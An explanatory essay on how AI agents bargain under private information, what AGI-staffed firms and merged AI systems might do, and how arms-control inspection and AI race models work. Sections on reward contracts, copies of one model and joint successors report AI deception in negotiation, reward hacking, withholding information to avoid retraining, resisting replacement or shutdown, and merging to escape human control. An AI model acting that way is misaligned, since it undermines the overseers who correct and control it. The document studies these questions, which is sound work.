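Prediction also affects who gets the gains. Shahidi and colleagues note that a firm with detailed knowledge of its customers can set a different price for each one. This allows more sales, but the firm may keep most of the benefit. Customers' AI agents may therefore withhold information to get lower prices.

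### Proving a secret instead of claiming it

The theorems about private information assume that a party can always pretend to have a different value or cost. If a factory can prove what its filter costs, for example by letting an AI system examine its accounts, it cannot pretend that the filter costs more, and the neighbours don't have to pay it to be honest.

The factory may not want to provide the proof. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where one party reveals private information and the other would use it to set terms that leave the first with no gain. In the earlier example, the filter was worth $100,000 to the neighbours and cost the factory either $70,000 or $90,000. A factory that proves its cost is $70,000 will get an offer of just over $70,000, so it would rather say nothing.

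In 2023, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a way round this using programs that can read each other, like Tennenholtz's. Each program discloses private information only if the other is committed to using it in an agreed way. DiGiovanni and Clifton gave conditions under which such programs can reach an efficient outcome without a mediator.

In the filter example, suppose the neighbours think the factory's cost is equally likely to be $70,000 or $90,000. Without disclosure, they do best to offer just over $70,000. This gains them about $30,000 half the time, or about $15,000 on average, compared with a certain $10,000 from offering $90,000. But a high-cost factory would refuse to fit a worthwhile filter at that price. With conditional disclosure, the factory could agree to prove its cost if the neighbours' program is bound to pay that cost plus a fifth of the gain from fitting the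 filter. The price would then be $76,000 or $92,000, so the factory would make $6,000 or $2,000 instead of almost nothing, and the neighbours' average gain would rise to $16,000.

#### Why a party might still refuse

Now suppose the neighbours think there is only a 25% chance that the cost is $70,000. Their best offer is then $90,000, which the factory always accepts. A low-cost factory makes $20,000 this way, so it has reason to reject a deal that requires proof. But if high-cost factories start proving their costs to get slightly better prices, the neighbours will conclude that any factory that offers no proof has low costs, and they will reduce their offer to it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described this kind of unravelling in 1981.

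A party may stay silent when it gains nothing from others learning its private information. *From Design to Disclosure* finds that an informed party can then do as well as if it could commit in advance to how much it would reveal. But in some other equilibria, it does worse than if it could prove nothing. A low-cost factory may therefore oppose the technology that makes proof possible.

Conditional disclosure also has limits. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that it requires the parties to reveal their programs' source code, which may be impractical. Some facts are harder to prove than others. Accounts can show what a filter costs, but no document shows how much a homeowner minds an ugly building. An AI agent could prove that its owner gave it a minimum of $75,000, but not that this was the owner's true minimum.

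#### Committing to forget

A party may also refuse because the information is useful outside the deal. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that someone buying information wants to inspect it before paying, but no longer needs to pay once they have seen it. Schlegel and Sun argue that AI agents, unlike people, can choose to forget what they have seen.

Their proposal relies on trusted execution environments, which are secure areas of a computer chip that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The chip can also prove to outsiders which program it is running. An inventor could show a secret formula to a buyer's AI agent inside one of these areas. The agent would decide whether to buy, and if it declined, the program would delete everything the agent had learned. Schlegel and Sun report that running AI models this way on one type of Nvidia chip slows them by less than 7%.

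Schlegel and Sun apply the same idea to war. Before war broke out in 1904, Japan couldn't convince Russia of its strength without giving away its plan of attack. Schlegel and Sun imagine that each side's general could inspect the other's bases, negotiate a settlement and then forget the details. AI inspectors that did this might let two states bargain on the basis of their real military strength without exposing their weaknesses.

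But the result of the inspection can itself reveal information. If Russia's AI agent recommended large concessions, Russia would learn that Japan was stronger than it looked, even if it didn't learn why. The hardware isn't fully secure either. Schlegel and Sun cite attacks that extracted secrets from a chip's timing and memory use. Two companies discussing a patent might accept that risk, but governments would have far more to lose. Making the agents forget what they inspected protects a secret plan of attack, but neither side would have anyone to enforce the settlement if the other broke it.

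### How AI agents bargain today

Anthropic tested bargaining by AI agents in December 2025. About 70 people let agents based on its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week, and the agents closed 186 deals worth over $4,000. Two larger studies put AI agents in artificial markets, where the researchers knew exactly what each deal was worth.

#### A buyer who knows the demand

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had a seller and a buyer negotiate a supply contract. The seller could make a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The two sides had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

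The main experiment used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each playing against a copy of itself, in a total of 2,160 negotiations. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and obtained 95.4% of the possible gains. A deal was always worthwhile in this experiment and both sides knew it, so the results do not show that AI agents can overcome Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit.

The AI agents took an average of 2.98 rounds, while theory predicts 1.25 for players in equilibrium. The instructions specified that delay reduced the value of a deal. After this reduction, the agents kept only 66% of the possible gains, compared with 96% in equilibrium. The strongest models took the most rounds. Each round lasts only seconds for an AI agent, so in practice the delay might reduce a deal's value very little.

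Stronger models made fewer bad mistakes. The weakest model from each company accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations overall, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest.

Private information still affected behaviour. Liang and Xu classified the buyers' reasoning and found that high-demand buyers pretended to have low demand in 13.8% of their turns on average, compared with 1.3% for low-demand buyers. High-demand buyers also got about 7% fewer units than would have been best, although this shortfall could have other causes.

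Buyers got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. But strong models did not always bargain well. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the best models from the other two companies.

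#### When more information makes things worse

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied how much AI agents knew about each other. They tested ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and told each agent to maximise its own gain. In the barter experiment, two agents swapped goods. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price.

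With partial information, the AI agents knew only how the others ranked the goods, or which buyers and sellers had the highest values and costs. With full information, they knew the exact figures. The table shows what share of the possible gains some of the models obtained.

| Market | Model | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barter | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Barter | GPT-5.1 | 97% | 88% |
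| Barter | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |

Full information helped some models find better swaps, but it also showed the AI agents how much they could demand. In the barter experiment, several models made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total gain. In the auction, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so bids often fell below asking prices even when both sides would have gained from a sale.

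In a third experiment, Erdogan and colleagues had a buyer and a seller haggle over a single item, using only cases where a sale was worthwhile. When each side could send two messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the deals became much more one-sided.

The results also depended on how complicated the market was. With ten types of goods instead of two, full information improved the outcome for nine of the ten models, because good swaps were harder to find without it. Longer conversations could partly make up for missing information. When Erdogan and colleagues gave the AI agents no information about each other's values, allowing twelve messages instead of two raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains by 31 percentage points.

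Four models also negotiated through a mediator, a third copy of the same model that tried to maximise the total gain. Each side could accept or reject its proposal. The mediator did best with full information and came close to the maximum gain, while AI agents that negotiated directly on the same markets did better with partial information. This supports disclosing secrets to a neutral program rather than to the other side. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values, which a real mediator would have to get from parties that might lie.

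These are controlled games with stated values, and Erdogan and colleagues did not measure how much a model's answers vary when it faces the same market again. Results also differed so much between models that the next generation might behave differently. Even so, the results show that removing private information doesn't guarantee that self-interested AI agents will bargain efficiently.

### When everyone has an AI agent

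Some obstacles to bargaining grow when bargaining takes less effort. Suppose an employer has time to interview ten people. When applying takes an evening, 20 people apply and all of them want the job. If AI agents can write applications with no effort from the applicant, 500 people might apply, but only the same 20 really want the job. An employer who picks ten at random will then interview, on average, fewer than one person who really wants it.

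In a comment on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's website, a reader objected that the evening's work was a transaction cost but also showed that the applicant was serious. The reader added that AI interviewers might solve the problem, so the overall effect is hard to predict. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to deliberately reintroduce some of the lost costs, for example by charging people for each post. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for each page they read.

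Sellers can also respond to better shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops, but it largely didn't. Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could even increase them, because each seller would face less competition for its customers if agents matched people more closely to products that suit them.

Another concern is that some people will have stronger AI agents than others. Krier notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's and expects AI agents to become just as cheap. But Shahidi and colleagues point out that if AI agents negotiate better with more computing power, using one could cost more when the stakes are higher. A reader of Krier's essay worried that people with stronger agents could also cheat the payment system and avoid punishment.

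Krier suggests giving everyone a basic AI agent or a voucher to pay for one, much as courts provide public defenders. For decisions about a community's values, he would give each person an equal vote instead of letting the richest bidder win. He also accepts that AI agents can't decide who should start with which rights. A poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply just because he needs the money.

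Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, argues that the benefits of AI agents will lag well behind the technology, perhaps by many years. Electric light was easy to add to a farmhouse, but tractors and electric pumps did more for farming and took much longer to spread. Farmers needed new ploughs, bigger farms, grain silos and mechanics before they could make full use of a tractor.

Bryan assumes people will be able to tell an AI agent what they want and trust it to pursue that. The agent still has to get information from people inside the company. If a car maker's AI agent is choosing a new part, workers may hide how much time the part would save them so that they can keep working at a comfortable pace. The agent then has to pay them an information rent, just as a human manager would. Managers whose careers depend on the choice will also try to influence it.

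Other companies and regulators also have to accept what an AI agent does. AI agents might write a 20,000-page contract that covers more possibilities than any person could follow. Bryan asks who would sign it, and whether that person should be liable for terms they could not read or understand.

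## Would AI agents with shared goals escape the principal-agent problem?

Bryan's car workers hide how much time a new part would save because they want an easier pace while the company wants more output. AI agents that wanted only what the company wanted would have no reason to hide the savings. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argued that companies staffed by such agents could grow far larger than companies staffed by people.

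### Copies that can ask one another for the truth

Large companies can spread fixed costs over more sales. They can also avoid adding one profit margin on top of another. Suppose one company is the only maker of boat engines and another is the only maker of boats. An engine costs $20,000 to make, and the rest of the boat costs nothing. The boat maker can sell 20 boats a year at $80,000 each or 40 at $60,000, with the price falling by $1,000 for every extra boat.

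When the engine maker and boat maker are separate companies, the engine maker earns the most by charging $60,000 for an engine. The boat maker then sells 20 boats at $80,000, and the two companies make a combined profit of $1.2 million. If they merge, the engine division can supply engines at cost. The merged company then cuts the price of a boat to $60,000, sells 40 and makes a profit of $1.6 million.

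Dai, a computer engineer, thinks companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. He imagined a company whose workers are all AGI systems that try to do what the chief executive wants. This would eliminate almost all the costs that come from people wanting different things, including monitoring, auditing and deals that fail because of private information.

Copies of one AGI with shared goals could ask each other for the truth, since none would gain by lying. In the earlier example, a town that bought water from a company with hidden costs gained $10 on average, but would have gained $13 if it had known the costs. A supplier that shared the town's aims would tell it the costs. Judging by output alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run an entire economy.

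### What honest answers leave unsolved

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that AGI might solve principal-agent problems without solving problems of information. Dai answered that Shah might have a different problem in mind. Parties that want different things can't trust each other's answers. Shared values make the answers honest, but passing them on and making sense of them still takes time and effort.

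Shah thought the second could be large. When he worked in big companies, he did not feel at odds with their aims, but their plans were too complicated for him to understand easily. Dai answered with the economist Robin Hanson's description of companies whose divisions run almost independently while the chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. In the boat example, the engine division could manage itself if it charged the boat division only what an engine costs.

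Shah objected that divisions of one company would no longer face the test of competing with other firms. Dai suggested keeping separate accounts for each division and closing those that lost money, but accepted that it could be hard to judge how much a division helped the others. Shah became more convinced that conflicting interests cause most of the cost. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that people can coordinate poorly even when their values match perfectly.

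The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* centres on the difficulty of sharing knowledge. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied that no board could get the information, because much of it concerns temporary details, such as which lorry is half empty today, and people often cannot put what they know into words. He therefore wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot. The board would lack this information even if every shopkeeper were perfectly loyal to it.

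### When headquarters knows what the manager knows

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, modelled how AI could weaken Hayek's argument. Their simplest model is a chain with a headquarters and two local managers, each of whom might run a café. No contract can specify how much effort a manager should put into learning what the neighbourhood likes, so her incentive to learn depends on who owns the café. If she owns it, she can carry on alone if talks with headquarters break down, so she keeps more of what her effort produces and has more reason to make the effort.

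The model compares this advantage with the gains from running the cafés together. Let *α* be the value of a manager's extra effort when she works alone, as a share of its value when she works with headquarters. Let *λ* be the factor by which that effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés.

Each party is paid its average contribution across the six orders in which the three could join the business. In three of the six, a manager joins before headquarters and contributes only what she can do alone. In one, she joins just after headquarters and before the other manager. In the remaining two she joins last, and her contribution is the same whoever owns the cafés. Owning her café therefore gives her an incentive of 1/6 + *α*/2 from the first four orders, compared with *λ*/6 if headquarters owns both. Central ownership is sure to be better if:

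*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

If *α* is 0.2, for example, joint direction has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

This assumes that headquarters can run a café without its manager. In the case Hayek described it can't, because the manager's knowledge stays in her head. Owning the second café then gives headquarters nothing extra to offer the first manager, and local ownership is better however large *λ* is. AI can change this by learning from sales records, transcripts and the work of experts. Once headquarters can get the manager's knowledge, the condition above applies again.

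Headquarters also has to be able to use what it learns. For *N* similar cafés, of which headquarters can handle *K*, the condition becomes:

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, *λ* must exceed about 6 if headquarters can handle only 20 of them, but just 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Dai's argument would go further, because a manager that shared headquarters' aims would work hard without owning anything, which would remove this reason for local ownership.

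Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retail. In the 1980s, headquarters at the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But most of this happened before powerful AI, and market concentration can have many causes. Market concentration also doesn't measure how much freedom local managers have lost.

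Some decisions would probably stay local even if AI made all of them. A signal from Earth takes several minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act by itself. On Earth, AI still performs worse in rare situations with little data, and the law may require a human to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

### Building a joint successor

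Copies of one AI system may start with the same values, but systems from different developers probably won't. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed a way for them to cooperate. Companies can trade, which requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which creates new agency costs. Two AI systems could instead build a third one that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and hand it everything they own. They would have to check the new system only once, while building it. Dai thought any society of AI systems might eventually merge into one.

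The plan requires the systems to be honest about their goals. Suppose the successor will have 100 units of computing power to divide between medical research, which the first system wants, and mathematics, which the second wants. Each system's gain is proportional to the square root of the computing power spent on its goal, and the successor maximises the total gain. Medical research gets 50 units if both systems care equally, but 80 if the first claims to care twice as much.

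A fixed equal split would remove this temptation, but a system that privately expected to secure 60 units on its own would refuse it. Others might claim to expect 60 to get a better deal. Merging would therefore replace years of bargaining with one very important negotiation, in which both sides still have private information.

In an online discussion of the idea, one commenter objected that dividing the gains is a major obstacle for AI systems as well as for people. Another replied that enforcement is usually the bigger obstacle, and that AI systems able to inspect their own goals could divide the gains by a formal rule. But such a rule needs the true goals as inputs, so each system would have to know its own goals and prove them to the other.

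Dai expected it to be much easier to check a new system during construction than to prove what code an existing one is running. This is plausible if the goal is written in readable code, but developers train today's systems and cannot simply read off their goals. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that even people who have chosen AI agents' rewards can't be sure what the agents are optimising. Two AI systems that trained a successor might have the same problem. They would also need to know that neither had held back computing power to compete with the successor.

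If these obstacles can be overcome, merging could make it harder for people to stay in control. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai points out that a system that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't. Safer systems might therefore lose out to those that can merge. Hanson had hoped that AI systems would respect human property if they used the same laws to keep peace among themselves. Dai replied that merged systems would not need such laws.

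### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Dai's company works only if the chief executive can give the AI workers the right aims. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that this is hard for many of the same reasons that writing a complete contract is hard. Even an agreement as specific as delivering 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People rely on law and custom to fill these gaps, while an AI system may simply follow the reward it has. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle around the targets without finishing the race.

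Designers can't foresee every situation, and trying to foresee more takes time and money. Some aims are hard to express in a form a system can learn. Designers may therefore start with an imperfect reward and plan to improve it later. But a capable system that expects the change might withhold information to keep its current reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that economists' models of strategic behaviour can apply to an AI system even though its designer meant to give it no interests of its own.

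Copies of an AI can share a mistaken aim. Suppose a chief executive wants lasting profits but rewards AI workers for this quarter's sales. The copies in sales, accounts and customer service may be honest with one another and cooperate perfectly to increase sales at the expense of lasting profits. A human accountant with different motives might have objected. Sharing an aim removes the conflict between departments but not the one between the chief executive and the workforce.

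Hadfield and Koh agree with Dai that the usual limits on company size seem to come from human traits, such as slow communication and a dislike of work. But they warn that copies tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 human branch managers each have an independent 10% chance of misreading a new rule, about ten will get it wrong and the rest may notice. If the managers are copies that all read it the same way, there is a 10% chance that all 100 get it wrong.

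AI agents may also have different aims because companies train them for different jobs. One might maximise the number of customers it serves, while another might minimise refunds. Hadfield and Koh suggest that such agents may need contracts with one another, and perhaps some form of money, even inside a single company.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to systems in which an AI supervisor gives tasks to other AI agents. The supervisor hasn't seen everything the other agents have read, can't work out from their parameters how they will behave, and may not see the reasoning behind their answers. Using copies of one model wouldn't remove these gaps, because the supervisor still wouldn't have read its subordinates' documents.

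Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that hidden information does no strategic harm while everyone has the same aims. They argue that aims do diverge, relying largely on tests in which models acted against their instructions, for example after learning that they were about to be replaced. Because the situations were simulated, the tests show that aims can diverge but not how often they do in ordinary work.

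### Do copies of one model want the same things?

Copies of a model will work against each other if their instructions conflict. In Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers misled sellers that were copies of the same model, and in Wyse and colleagues' board game, copies broke 32% of the promises they made to each other. But the researchers had told each agent to pursue its own gain. A company could give all its copies the same goal, so these results matter less than whether a model's values stay the same from one situation to another.

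In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by making one option gradually better. A model that would rather fund a cure for a disease than a museum should still prefer the cure if it also has fewer side effects. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 options, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. They counted a model as consistent if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

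OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41% of these tests without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%, so greater capability did not reliably make values more coherent. The tests are strict, because one small dip counts as a failure. Still, two copies of a model that see slightly different descriptions of a problem may make choices that don't fit a single set of values.

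The answer may also depend on whether a model treats its copies' interests as its own. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models about another deployment identical to their own. The models called it "me" in fewer than 1% of responses. Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on statements about what "I" refers to. Versions that learned to identify with their parameters called the copy "me" 70% of the time, compared with 80% for those that learned to identify with their goal and 0% for those that learned to identify with the process currently running.

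People can share an aim without thinking they are the same person, so the low initial figure does not show that copies have different aims. The versions that identified with their running process are more worrying, because they rejected a proposal to end that process 52 percentage points more often than the original models did. Two copies that each want their own process to continue have the same kind of goal but can still come into conflict, like two people who each want the last seat in a lifeboat.

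Model versions that identified with something copies can share, such as parameters or goals, were more willing to let an identical deployment replace them. But when given the chance to design a successor, they also tended to make it a continuation of themselves, which would make it harder to trust them to build a joint successor. These results all come from choices in written scenarios, and the models might behave differently in real work.

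AI agents seem willing to share information. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) found that in 493 of 501 cases, AI agents that saw a result stored by another agent went on to read a stored result, although nobody had asked them to coordinate. They were less reliable at contributing results. Without a general instruction about how to work, three-quarters of the agents based on GPT-6 Astra found the shared memory empty and never saved their own intermediate result. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that separate AI agents at OpenAI helped their "peers", sometimes at the expense of their own tasks, but that their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

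### Larger organisations and the people outside them

The evidence doesn't yet show that copies of an AI reliably share aims, but developers may get better at training them to. If they do, agency costs inside an organisation could fall a lot. Its customers, suppliers and regulators would still want different things from it, so it would still have reasons to mislead them. The chief executive would also remain an agent of the shareholders, and with a workforce that always obeyed, could more easily carry out the shareholders' wishes or ignore them.

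Larger organisations could also have more political influence. In the earlier example, two industries of 1,000 companies each competed for a rule worth $100 million, and free riding kept their total lobbying to $50,000. If each industry merged into a single company, Tullock's formula predicts that the two would spend $50 million between them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that companies whose AI systems search for and summarise the news could influence what voters learn.

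Dai thought some governments might try to outcompete other countries by putting their whole economy under one AGI that answered to a leader or a small group. A ruler who depends on thousands of officials runs the risk that some will refuse an order. This risk is an agency cost for the ruler, but it can protect everyone else. Replacing the officials with obedient copies of the AGI would remove both the cost and the protection.

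Shah expected competition law to keep restraining companies, and was more worried about governments that no longer depended on their people. Dai replied that countries limit monopolies partly because monopolies are inefficient, a reason that would weaken if AGI made them efficient. He accepted that public fear of concentrated power would remain in some countries. Shah doubted that economic competition alone would force countries to centralise, because a less efficient country survives unless another conquers it. Dai thought such a country would still fall behind in resources and bargaining power, and so have less say over the future.

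## Can rivals verify limits on a powerful technology?

A country that fears falling behind its rivals may still prefer an agreement under which all of them slow down, and governments have the same reason to limit weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that armed forces took up about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016, and that rivals could have reached the same outcome by negotiating, without the expense. A country can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in, so the usual explanation for why rivals don't negotiate limits, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, leaves the harder question of why countries so often refuse inspections.

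### Too little inspection and too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections reveal more than whether a country is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Inspections must therefore be thorough enough that the inspected country would expect to be caught if it cheated, but reveal so little that the inspecting country would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. If inspections that thorough would reveal too much, no deal is possible.

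Suppose a deal is worth $20 billion to each of two countries, compared with having no deal. The inspected country would gain $60 billion by arming in secret if inspectors missed it, but nothing if they caught it. If they catch cheating with probability *p*, cheating is worth $60 billion × (1 − *p*) on average.

More thorough inspections also reveal more about the inspected country's defences. Breaking the deal to exploit this knowledge is worth $25 billion × *p* if few secrets lie near the banned weapons, and $50 billion × *p* if many do.

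| Chance of catching a cheat | Gain from cheating | Gain from exploiting inspections (few secrets nearby) | Gain from exploiting inspections (many secrets nearby) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $36 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 60% | $24 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion |
| 70% | $18 billion | $17.5 billion | $35 billion |
| 80% | $12 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| 100% | $0 | $25 billion | $50 billion |

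Each country keeps the deal only if it would gain no more than $20 billion by breaking it. If there are few secrets nearby, any level of inspection between 67% and 80% works. If there are many, no level works, because the inspected country would cheat at any level below 67% and the inspecting country would break the deal at any level above 40%.

Dividing the gains differently doesn't help. If the inspecting country handed over $5 billion of its share, the other would comply at 58%. But the inspecting country would have only $15 billion left to lose, so it would break the deal at any level above 30%.

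Coe and Vaynman's own model runs over many periods and lets only one country arm, though they find similar results in their online appendix when both can. The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected country could safely open up as much as necessary.

Countries can also do without inspectors if spies and satellites provide enough information. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers and only inspectors could have told which it was making. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how depleted its stocks of war material were.

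Iraq had stopped its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman argue that thorough enough inspections would have satisfied the Americans, since a survey after the invasion settled the question. But the survey team worked after Saddam's government had fallen, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have done while he was in power.

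Much of the evidence comes from what officials said and wrote at the time. Officials who disliked a deal for other reasons could also have cited security, so the trade-off may have been decisive less often than these records suggest.

### A treaty with inspectors and a treaty without them

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Earlier treaties had covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. The banned missiles sat on launchers that could move at night, so the INF Treaty needed inspectors.

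In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have exposed their radar and stealth technology to Soviet spies.

In the second round, the Americans asked for intrusive inspections at only one production plant. They had devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, because they decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing these would embarrass the army but wouldn't help the Americans in a war. Both sides knew some cheating could still go unnoticed,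 but they signed, and by 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, had no inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons and thought they had little military value, so it expected a rival to gain little from cheating.

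The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe them. Much of what Western governments learned about the programme came from a scientist who defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

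Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and its defences against biological attack. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it thought the draft both fell below the minimum and exceeded the maximum.

Differences between the technologies probably matter as much as those between the treaties. Missiles are large and come from a few factories, while anthrax bacteria can grow in a small room, in the same equipment that makes vaccines. Inspectors looking for anthrax would have to visit far more places and study them more closely.

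Inspections also help only if someone acts on the findings. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Washington is usually slow to respond when the other side breaks an arms-control agreement, because it wants to protect the arms-control process. The history of the INF Treaty gives this some support. Its inspections ended in 2001, and the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, which Russia denied, but withdrew only in 2019. A slow response can be reasonable if the other limits are still useful, but it makes cheating more attractive, as delayed punishment does in any repeated agreement.

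### When it is dangerous to know how close a rival is

Inspectors may also reveal how much progress a country has made. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that knowing this can make a race to build powerful AI more dangerous.

In their model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

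A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures the enmity between teams, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, differences in skill matter more than the advantage from cutting corners.

The safety level that teams choose in equilibrium depends on what they know, and never exceeds 1:

- If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all choose *μ*/(*en*).
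- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team.

To illustrate the third rule, suppose *e* is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. At a safety level of 0.3, the leader's score equals the best its rival could achieve with no precautions. If the leader were any more careful, the rival could overtake it.

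The table gives the risk of disaster with two teams and an *e* of 1.

| Importance of skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When all teams' capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will take risks if they find they are closely matched.

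More competitors can increase the risk. When *μ* is 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% if the teams have no information, and from 42% to 67% if all information is public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge.

Even in this model, public information does not always increase the danger. If *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 1, the risk is 56% when each of two teams knows only its own capability and 42% when everything is public. Teams that dislike each other less have less reason to compete over a small lead.

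#### Adding luck to the race

A more careful team might still win by having a good idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the earlier model but let luck affect who wins. If two countries have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability:

1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

Here *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. Suppose two equally capable countries are equally careful, and one then lowers its safety level by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if *m* is 1, and to 65% if *m* is 6. Armstrong and colleagues in effect assume that *m* is infinite, so the same cut would make victory certain.

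When luck plays a large enough part in who wins, two countries that discover they are level have little to gain from cutting corners, and two that discover they are far apart still compete less. Public information is therefore safer than private information unless small leads are decisive. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, which has high enmity, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two once *m*, which measures how decisive a lead is, exceeds 6.

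The assumption about luck accounts for most of the difference between the two models, and nobody can measure *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that *m* is low when researchers are still looking for a workable approach and high when they are improving a known one. If so, a race to scale up familiar methods would be more dangerous than a race to find new ones.

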